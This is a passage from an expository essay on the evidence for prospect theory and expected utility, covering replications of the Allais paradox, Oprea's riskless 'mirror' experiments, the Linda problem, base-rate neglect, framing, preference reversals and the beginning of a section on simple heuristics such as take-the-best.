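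The word "cumulative" refers to how the theory handles gambles with several prizes. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, so its formula could favor a plainly worse gamble. Suppose one gamble offers a 10% chance of $100, and another offers a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Nobody should prefer the second, since it is never better and sometimes worse. But the theory gives small chances extra weight, so the two 5% chances weigh 0.13 each, or 0.26 together, while the 10% chance weighs 0.19. With these weights, the 1979 formula makes the worse gamble about 40% more valuable. Kahneman and Tversky had avoided the problem by assuming that people discard obviously inferior gambles before weighing anything.

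The 1992 version makes a prize's weight depend on its rank among the prizes. The prize's weight is the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight of the chance of winning more. The $99 prize then gets w(0.10) − w(0.05) ≈ 0.186 − 0.132 ≈ 0.055, and the gamble that contains it is correctly rated slightly worse.

The same rule applies to Allais's problem. The chance of 500 million gets a weight of w(0.10) = 0.186 and the chance of 100 million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 0.725. Someone with these weights makes both typical choices if 500 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to her as 100 million. Under expected utility theory, no ratio produces both choices. But the median value function makes 500 million worth 4.1 times as much, so someone with the median figures throughout would choose the chance of 500 million in both questions. Tversky and Kahneman estimated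 these figures from prizes of at most $400, and the figures evidently don't apply to fortunes. Their theory can accommodate Allais's result, but only with a value function that flattens out much more at high stakes.

Cumulative prospect theory is incomplete because it assumes that people first frame a choice, which includes settling what counts as a gain or a loss, but does not explain how. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory did. The students' answers were also too inconsistent for any theory with stable values and weights to predict perfectly. When they priced six of the gambles again in another session, the correlation between the two sets of prices averaged only 0.55.

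### How well the findings hold up

The original prospect theory results have held up much better than the many well-known psychology results that failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, converting the sums into current local money. Like the original respondents, the participants chose between hypothetical prizes.

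In the pooled data, Ruggeri and colleagues reproduced the 1979 result on 16 of the 17 questions. They also reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, which matter more because expected utility theory makes predictions about pairs. Ten of the contrasts held in every country. The others all concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Of the effects estimated for single questions in single countries, 77% were smaller than in 1979.

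By their count, 91% of the pairs of answers fitted prospect theory and only about 44% fitted expected utility theory. Part of this gap would appear even if people answered at random, because prospect theory permits more patterns of answers. Two questions with two options each allow four patterns. Expected utility theory permits two of them, and prospect theory in some version permits those two plus the switch that it was designed to explain. Random answers would therefore fit prospect theory 75% of the time and expected utility theory 50% of the time. The result for prospect theory is still well above chance, and the result for expected utility theory is below it.

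These results show that people in many countries still respond to Kahneman and Tversky's questions as people did in 1979. They leave open what happens with other prizes and odds. The review by Blavatskyy and colleagues covers 81 experiments from 29 studies of Allais's problem. Its companion, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, covers 143 designs from 39 articles and gives totals for both effects:

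| | Usual switch | No systematic switch | Opposite switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's problem (81 designs) | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common-ratio problem (143 designs) | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

The shares are percentages of experimental designs rather than of participants. A design shows an opposite switch if significantly more participants gambled when one option was certain and then chose the safer option when winning was unlikely than did the reverse. Both patterns violate expected utility theory.

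The result depends a lot on how the experimenter sets up the experiment. The next table gives five of the experiments on Allais's problem that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed. John Conlisk ran two of them in 1989. The others are by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), Chris Starmer (1992), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016).

| Experiment | Participants | Consistent with expected utility | Usual switch | Opposite switch |
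|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, hypothetical millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same sums in a gamble with several stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, small real prizes in a laboratory | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Starmer, small real prizes, even split of the odds | 124 | 63.7% | 8.9% | 27.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, one of four similar designs | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

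Across all the experiments, stating the odds directly, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raised the share of people who made the usual switch by about 14 percentage points. Hypothetical prizes raised it by about 10 points, though this estimate is less certain. The switch was also more common when the middle prize was close to the top one, as in another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is not a robust regularity. They consider it remarkably good for a theory to fit more than nine in ten participants, as expected utility theory does in Huck and Müller's laboratory experiment.

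Their conclusion is right about the usual switch but overstates how well choices fit expected utility theory. In the last row of the table, 59% of participants violated the theory, mostly in the unexpected direction. The laboratory with small real prizes is also only one setting. Huck and Müller asked a representative sample of the Dutch public similar questions and found more violations, with about a quarter of that sample violating the theory when the prizes were small and real. Tversky and Kahneman found violations among financial professionals too. They asked 156 money managers to choose between hypothetical bets of up to $75,000 on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% made a pair of choices that violated the independence axiom.

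The opposite switch is a problem for prospect theory too. One of Starmer's questions offered a choice between a sure middle prize and a gamble with a 10% chance of the top prize, an 80% chance of the middle one and a 10% chance of nothing. The other offered a choice between a 20% chance of the middle prize and a 10% chance of the top one. With the 1992 weights, a person takes the sure prize if the top prize is worth less than 2.55 times as much to her as the middle one, and takes the 10% chance of the top prize if it is worth more than 1.40 times as much. The middle prize was about 0.4 of the top one, so on the median value function the top prize was worth about 2.2 times as much, and prospect theory predicts the usual switch. The opposite switch would require a ratio both above 2.55 and below 1.40, so these weights cannot produce it with any value function. Yet three times as many participants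 made the opposite switch as made the usual one.

### Errors and ranks

Some of the switching may be due to mistakes. Dividing both gambles' chances of winning by four also divides the difference between their expected utilities by four, so a person has less reason to prefer one over the other. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite the economist Graham Loomes's argument that people who choose with some random error will therefore err more often in the long-odds question. Suppose that someone prefers the safer gamble in both questions but chooses it only 80% of the time when 3,000 is certain. On a standard model of error, in which the log of the odds of choosing an option is proportional to its advantage in expected utility, she would choose the safer gamble only 59% of the time in the long-odds question, where its advantage is a quarter as large. An experimenter would see many more switches from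 safe to risky than from risky to safe, even though her preferences obey the independence axiom.

Errors of this kind push a person's choices towards an even split but never beyond it. They could therefore weaken a majority for the safer option, but they don't easily explain why 65% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose the riskier one. Even in a group with mixed preferences, such errors could raise the riskier option's share from 20% to at most 60%.

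In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), Christina McGranaghan and colleagues sought a better test by asking 900 people online to state amounts that would make them indifferent between options. Errors in such amounts should cancel out on average if they are as likely to be too high as too low. They found no systematic preference for switching, although the same participants did switch when they chose between gambles in the usual way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid have since compared the two methods in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026). A valuation is not a perfectly neutral measure, since people may think differently when they name an amount than when they pick an option. But given the 2024 result, researchers cannot safely treat the common-ratio effect as a direct measure of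 people's preferences.

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested another of the theory's assumptions, that a prize's weight depends on its rank. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of prize X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where X is the largest prize and Z the smallest. The experimenter raises Y by a few dollars and finds the cut in Z that exactly cancels out the increase. The size of the cut shows how much weight Y has relative to Z. The experimenter then lowers X to somewhere between Y and Z and repeats the procedure. This makes Y the best prize instead of the middle one, without changing Y or Z. On the 1992 figures, Y's weight should rise from w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.16 to w(0.3) = 0.32, so the cut in Z should nearly double.

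Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no change. Rank would make no difference if people weighted probabilities at face value, but they ruled this out by varying the probabilities and finding that the weights were not proportional to them. So the weights seemed to be distorted but did not seem to depend on rank, as in the 1979 version of the theory. That version predicts that people will prefer gambles with a prize split into several nearly equal parts, as in the example with $100 and $99, but Bernheim and Sprenger did not find this preference. They suggested that people value a gamble less when it has many different outcomes.

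Mohammed Abdellaoui, Chen Li, Peter Wakker and George Wu replied that the task had encouraged participants to use a shortcut for trading one amount against another, so their answers did not reveal their preferences. This worry is reasonable for a task in which people make small adjustments to two of three prizes, but it also creates a problem for prospect theory's defenders. If people drop the theory's weights whenever a task makes a shortcut convenient, the weights describe how they respond to certain kinds of question rather than a stable feature of how they value risk.

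### Predicting thousands of choices

When a study uses a single pair of gambles, the researcher can, within limits, determine which theory the results favor by choosing the prizes and odds. Joshua Peterson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021) by asking people online to choose between gambles in nearly 10,000 different pairs.

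They used neural networks, which are computer models that learn patterns from examples, to look for the best theory of a given form. For expected utility theory, the network had to multiply a utility by each stated probability and add up the results, but it could learn any utility function that improved its predictions. For prospect theory, it could also learn any function for weighting the probabilities. This method compares whole families of theories, because if the best member of a family predicts badly, the other members can't predict any better.

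Allowing the network to distort probabilities improved its predictions, so prospect theory again predicted choices better than expected utility theory. But in the most accurate models, the value of a gamble depended on the rest of the problem, including the other gamble on offer. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model with much the same accuracy. It has two utility functions and two probability weighting functions, and a network sets how much each counts based on the features of the problem.

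This is stronger evidence against a match in choices than the Allais paradox is. An agent with one fixed utility function, or with prospect theory's fixed value and weighting functions and a fixed reference point, would value a gamble the same whatever the alternative was. People's choices apparently don't reflect a constant value. It's unclear from the model what people do instead, because several processes could yield the same percentages for each problem. Each person might have two ways of valuing prizes and move between them, or different people might have different ways, in proportions that vary with the problem. People might also use a few simple rules that the model's two pairs of curves happen to approximate.

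The 1979 questions are an example of the same difficulty. The priority heuristic, a rule that compares gambles one feature at a time and never multiplies a prize by a probability, also predicts both majority choices, so those choices aren't evidence that people follow prospect theory's steps rather than the heuristic's. Predictions help show which process people use only where the candidate processes lead to different choices, and even then they can only rule candidates out.

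Marcel Binz and colleagues worked at a larger scale in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama, Meta's large language model, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The tasks included gambles, memory and learning, among others. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialized models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

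Critics questioned whether Centaur predicts people's choices through a process anything like human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat strings of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same response. A participant who understood this would have obeyed, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions.

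One likely reason is that the transcripts contain each person's earlier choices. Someone who has picked the left-hand option six times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can exploit that without representing the task. Centaur might still be useful as a benchmark. If it predicts choices that a psychological theory misses, the behaviour has some regularity that the theory does not yet explain. But its accuracy is no evidence that people maximize expected utility, follow prospect theory or use any other particular rule, because the training never required the model to represent utilities or weights.

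### Gambles without risk

Predictive models don't explain why people weight probabilities unevenly. One possibility is that a small chance of a large prize excites people and any doubt about a likely prize bothers them. Another is that gambles are hard to value, so people make predictable errors. If people really like long shots, their preferences conflict with the normative theory, but if they only get the valuation wrong, they may still be trying to do what the theory requires.

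Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these answers by removing the risk. A lottery with a 10% chance of $25 can be described as a hundred boxes, ten of which hold $25 and the rest nothing, with the participant winning the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, she receives a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Her attitude to risk cannot change what a certain $2.50 is worth to her, so any other valuation is a mistake.

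Participants nevertheless valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They overvalued mirrors when few boxes held money and undervalued them when most did, which looks like probability weighting even though the task has no probabilities. Oprea also found apparent loss aversion where no one could lose anything. The people who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors tended to show them most strongly with lotteries, which suggests a shared cause. He concluded that much of the behaviour that inspired prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something presented in many pieces.

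The strongest criticism is that many participants may not have understood what a mirror was. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) and found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Those participants also violated dominance, for instance by valuing a better option below a worse one, at 5 to 10 times the rates in earlier studies. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors would pay, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

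The critics argue that confusion alone can produce the patterns the theory predicts. Suppose that two thirds of participants value every mirror correctly, and the rest give random answers between $0 and $25, which average $12.50. The group's average answer is then about $5.80 for the mirror worth $2.50, and about $19.20 for a mirror worth $22.50, in which ninety boxes hold money. The group seems to overweight small shares and underweight large ones, though no one in it does. Banki and colleagues explain in the revised version of their comment that noisy answers also create a correlation between mirrors and lotteries, because people who are confused about one tend to be confused about the other.

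In this example the median answers would still be $2.50 and $22.50, because most people answered correctly. The debate therefore turned to medians, which the critics had relied on. In his rejoinder, Oprea called their median results "knife edge", arguing that a small change in the data would overturn them and that a median poorly represents people's overall tendencies. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the use of medians. Lopsided errors, which are unavoidable when the right answer lies near one end of the scale, shift the average and so look like a bias. But if most people make a moderate error in the same direction, the median will shift too, so a median near the correct value is evidence against a general bias. The evidence is weaker when a large minority of answers lies well to one side of the median.

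In his longer response, Oprea also objected that some of the criticisms refute stronger claims than he made. He describes his empirical argument as the claim that complexity influences how people value lotteries. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a short answer to a blog post by Simonsohn, adds that he did not propose to replace prospect theory with complexity. He points out that prospect theory is descriptive and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes.

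The weaker claim is plausible and compatible with prospect theory as an as-if model. If people overweight small chances because they find gambles hard to value, the weighting function still predicts their choices, but it would be wrong to interpret it as a taste for risk. However, the data support even this claim less well than the original results suggested, because the people who passed the comprehension checks treated mirrors and lotteries differently.

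The answers of people who pass comprehension checks don't refute the complexity explanation either. Someone who understands a riskless mirror can value it with simple arithmetic, but she can't work out what a lottery is worth to her by arithmetic alone. People who pass the checks are probably also better at arithmetic than people who fail them. They could find mirrors easy and lotteries hard, in which case complexity would distort only their valuations of lotteries. A better experiment would make the riskless task as difficult as the lottery while ensuring that participants understood both. It would also test whether practice or help with the calculation changed their valuations of the lottery as well as of the riskless task.

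## Experiments on probability judgement and the wording of choices

When people choose between stated gambles, the experimenter gives them the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, they usually have to judge for themselves how likely the outcomes are, and expected utility theory then places two further requirements on them. Their probability judgements must be coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. Their preferences must also stay the same when an option is reworded without changing its outcomes.

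Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Someone who gives the Sahara a 90% chance of rain tomorrow is coherent as long as she gives it a 10% chance of staying dry. So experimenters usually have to compare at least two judgements to test for coherence, as they do with choices.

### The Linda problem

One of the simplest laws of probability is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Whenever A and B are both true, B is true, so the pair can't be more probable than B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule, using a description of a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and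 active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. This error is known as the conjunction fallacy.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer would break no rule. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried versions of the question that made this reading less likely or the rule easier to notice.

| Task | Participants | Favoured "feminist bank teller" |
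|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Pick the statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

A bet on the feminist bank teller wins only if a bet on the bank teller also wins, so more than half of the students in the fourth row chose the worse bet.

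Doctors made this error even when judging symptoms. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, both by itself and together with shortness of breath, which is typical. On problems of this kind, an average of 91% ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had taken a listed symptom to be one among possibly several, not the patient's only symptom.

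Another experiment avoided the word "probability". A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and participants would win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colours looks more like what the die would produce.

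### Base rates

Coherent beliefs must also stay consistent when new evidence comes in. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told participants that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and another heard that 70 were. Both groups read the same descriptions and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

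Bayes's rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, requires a much bigger difference:

odds of an engineer, given the description = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (probability that an engineer fits the description ÷ probability that a lawyer does)

The last factor is the same for both groups, so the odds in the second group should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds in the first. If the right answer for a description is 50% in the first group, it is about 84% in the second.

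Participants used the proportions correctly when they had no description, but when they read one that fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, they tended to answer 50% in both groups. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, though the small difference between 50% and 55% suggests that people underweighted the base rates rather than ignored them.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, explains such errors by attribute substitution. People asked a hard question often answer an easier, related one instead, usually without noticing. Asked how probable it is that Linda is a feminist bank teller, they may judge how closely she resembles one. Adding "feminist" increases the resemblance but lowers the probability. Substitution would also account for base-rate neglect, because a man's resemblance to a typical engineer doesn't depend on how many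 engineers are in the group.

To test this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman had a separate group of students rank the statements about Linda by how well she fitted each one. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical (correlation 0.98). This is good evidence that the students' answers tracked resemblance, but it doesn't show that students always confuse resemblance with probability. In the same paper, 65% of one group said that it is more representative of a Hollywood actress to have been divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic. The second group evidently didn't judge the numbers by resemblance.

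A theory of substitution should therefore predict when people will substitute. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, complain that representativeness, the technical term for this kind of resemblance, is hardly more than a label. This is too harsh on the Linda experiment, where the researchers measured resemblance separately and found that it predicted the answers. It is a fairer criticism of the programme as a whole, which had no model of the steps that lead a person to judge by resemblance in one problem and count cases in another.

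### The 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer had argued since 1991 that several of these findings weren't errors, and that many would disappear if experimenters asked about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, and the same journal issue carried Gigerenzer's rejoinder, *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "a striking mismatch between the rhetoric and the record". Collins's notes on the dispute, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, open with that line.

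They disagreed about whether a judgement about a single event can be wrong. Frequentists define probability as relative frequency in a class of cases, so they would not apply the conjunction rule to Linda, who is one woman and either is a bank teller or isn't. Gigerenzer argued that psychologists can't accuse people of violating a law that many statisticians think doesn't apply. He added that "probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible", and that a participant who assumes the description of Linda is there for a reason could sensibly choose one of them.

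Kahneman and Tversky replied that we can doubt whether a particular patient's chance of survival has an exact value and still know that she is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Most people would think it a mistake to deny this.

Their reply is convincing, especially about decisions. People have to decide whether to have a particular operation or take a particular job, so a theory that gave no probabilities to single events couldn't advise them. Someone who uses frequentism to defend the answers about Linda must also give up expected utility as a norm for most of the decisions people face. The bets show the mistake without relying on any interpretation of probability, since one ticket wins whenever the other does and sometimes when the other loses. Gigerenzer's point about meaning is stronger and probably explains some of the answers about Linda, but it can't explain the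 choices in the dice experiment.

The dispute over frequencies was more productive. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of format in 1983. Participants estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Format of the question | Participants | Gave the higher figure for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
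| Percentages, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers of men out of 100, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Gigerenzer attributed effects like this to evolution. He argued that people learned about their surroundings by counting cases, so their minds handle counts well and percentages badly. Kahneman and Tversky thought counts simply make it easier to see that one group contains the other. The result in the second row supports their explanation, because the error rate fell by half even though the question still used percentages.

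People also use base rates better when a problem is stated in frequencies. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Many doctors and medical students have said that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill. The problem is easier when stated in frequencies. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about one in 51 people who test positive is ill, or about 2%.

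Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 articles on problems of this kind in a 2017 meta-analysis. On average, about 4% of participants solved them when the problems gave probabilities, and about 24% when they gave frequencies. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had also found that people came much closer to Bayes's rule when they drew the engineers' and lawyers' descriptions from an urn themselves, and so could see that the sampling was random. How much people neglect base rates therefore depends on how the problem is presented, though some neglect remains in all the standard formats.

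Asking for frequencies reduces conjunction errors less when people don't see the two questions side by side. In a 1983 study, one group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would find in 2,000 words of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words had "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, yet the median estimate was 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky reported the same pattern in the Linda problem. People who estimated how many women like Linda were feminist bank tellers gave higher numbers than people who estimated how many were bank tellers.

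Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, suspected that some participants had read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone who was either. He and Kahneman designed further experiments in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work with 1,032 people in 2021. The participants gave frequencies, and different groups judged the conjunction and its parts. They again gave higher estimates for Linda as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller, and clearer wording didn't remove the effect. But a similar problem about a man called James produced no effect, so the fallacy doesn't occur with every description designed to produce it.

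Psychologists disagree about which kind of test is closer to ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a doctor or a judge normally considers one possibility at a time and is rarely prompted to compare it with a broader one. They acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't indicate how common such errors are. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos compare the problems to optical illusions, which people seldom see outside a laboratory and which rarely harm them. Whether errors of judgement are as harmless depends on the environments where people use their heuristics.

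### Framing

The wording of a question can also change which option people prefer. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. For one group, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. For the other group, 400 people would die under the first programme, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

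| Wording | Participants | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

The two versions describe the same outcomes. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording, because 72% and 22% differ by 50 percentage points. A utility function that depends only on how many people live and die cannot produce this result. In prospect theory, the answers change because people treat lives saved as gains and deaths as losses.

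The effect has replicated well. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same shift at roughly half the original size.

Some researchers doubt that the two versions mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version. In several experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers stated both how many would live and how many would die. An adviser who talks about lives saved may also be hinting that the programme is a good one. These objections weaken the disease problem as evidence against expected utility, because part of the shift may be a reasonable response to what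 the words imply.

They don't apply to another of the 1981 experiments, in which 150 students made two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the first decision, 84% of participants took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. The 73% who did both ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the participant wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a new group of 86 participants the combined outcomes, all of them picked the better option. With real money and amounts a fiftieth as large, 60% of another group still chose the worse combination.

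Both versions state every amount and probability, so the participants did not have to infer any. They seem to have evaluated each decision separately instead of combining them. This is a more serious problem for expected utility as a description of choice than ambiguous wording would be, because people always have other money and other decisions to make.

### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves when the options stay exactly the same and only the type of answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked participants to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other offered a lower chance of a large one. One pair was:

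- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The expected value is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. On average, they priced safe bets 7 cents below expected value and long shots $3.56 above it. Someone who did the same with this pair would ask $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot, which implies that she prefers the long shot. Yet participants chose the safe bet in about half of the pairs, and when they did, they usually put a higher price on the long shot.

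If she would also buy at these prices, a trader could exploit her. He sells her the long shot for $7.50, lets her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $3.88. He then has both bets again and $3.62 of her money, and neither bet has been played. In practice, people offer less to buy a bet than they ask to sell it, so she would probably lose less.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, participants named the most they would pay for each bet. In the third, participants played for real money after careful individual instruction, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones.

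| Experiment | Participants | Chose the safe bet: share who priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: share who priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The shares are of choices, since each participant saw several pairs.

Nearly all the reversals went in the same direction, which is hard to explain if participants merely changed their minds between choosing and naming their prices. They had time to do so in the first experiment, where the two tasks were about an hour apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences that differ between two times don't show that a person is inconsistent at either. Indifference is also an unlikely explanation, because people who reversed reported preferences as strong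 as those of people who didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also ruled out a simple model of random error. The model assumes that people have the same true preferences when they choose as when they set prices, but sometimes make mistakes in either task. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. To fit the three experiments, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can never be more than 0.25.

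They proposed that people price a bet by starting with the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. When choosing between bets, people would have no such starting point, and the odds and possible losses would matter more. The second experiment supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more participants priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses had a strong effect on choices and none on prices.

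The finding is one of the most robust in this literature. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from psychologists' methods, such as weak incentives, but they found it too. More recent experiments that allow for randomness in people's answers show that people's choices are fairly consistent with one another, as are the prices they give, but the choices and prices still disagree.

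### One set of beliefs and values

These results count against the idea that people consult a single stable set of beliefs and values whenever they judge or choose. If they did, the same participants wouldn't rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them. Random mistakes can't explain the results, because the errors run in predictable directions.

The statistician Dennis Lindley once told Tversky and Kahneman that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". They disagreed, and suspected that the incoherence goes deeper. The evidence on people's unprompted answers supports them, but it leaves open whether a person could be coherent within one format, such as choosing between bets or setting prices for them. Her choices and her prices could each follow an expected utility formula, but with different utilities. An economist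 who measured her utilities from her prices would then predict her choices badly.

People who choose inconsistently might become consistent on reflection. After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer with little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could exploit their choices to take their money. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they really felt. The interviewers were pressing for consistency, so some of the nine may have given in without being convinced.

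Even sincere revisions wouldn't show that people had coherent preferences all along. In the problem with two simultaneous decisions, reflection leads to an obvious answer because one combination is better whatever happens. In the disease problem, however, a person who notices that her two preferences conflict can become consistent by always choosing the certain programme or by always choosing the gamble, and expected utility theory permits both.

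## Simple heuristics and the environments they suit

Coherent judgements don't guarantee that someone will do well in life, and people without them often manage well enough. Herbert Simon, whose work inspired the research on ecological rationality, proposed that people often satisfice, which means they decide what would be good enough (their "aspiration level") and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a flat might accept the first offer of at least €300,000, and lower that figure if two months pass without one. To maximize expected utility, the seller would need to assign a probability to every possible later offer and calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile.

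Simon attributed this to the structure of the task as well as to the limits of the mind. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that chess has a best line of play, but no person or computer can work it out. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's abilities as the other, because psychologists must study both to understand the behaviour.

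Starting in the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues wrote heuristics as procedures that a computer could run, so that they could measure how well each one did on real data. One of their examples resembles Friedman and Savage's billiard player. A baseball fielder runs to catch a high ball as if he had solved the equations for its flight. Experiments suggest that he follows a simpler rule, which is to fix his eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He reaches the right place without working out where it is, whereas a player who had solved the equations could run straight there and wait.

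### Take-the-best

The best-known of these procedures is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). Their task was to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person has heard of only one of the cities, she infers that it is the larger. If she has heard of both, she uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city:

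1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Infer that the city with the cue is larger.

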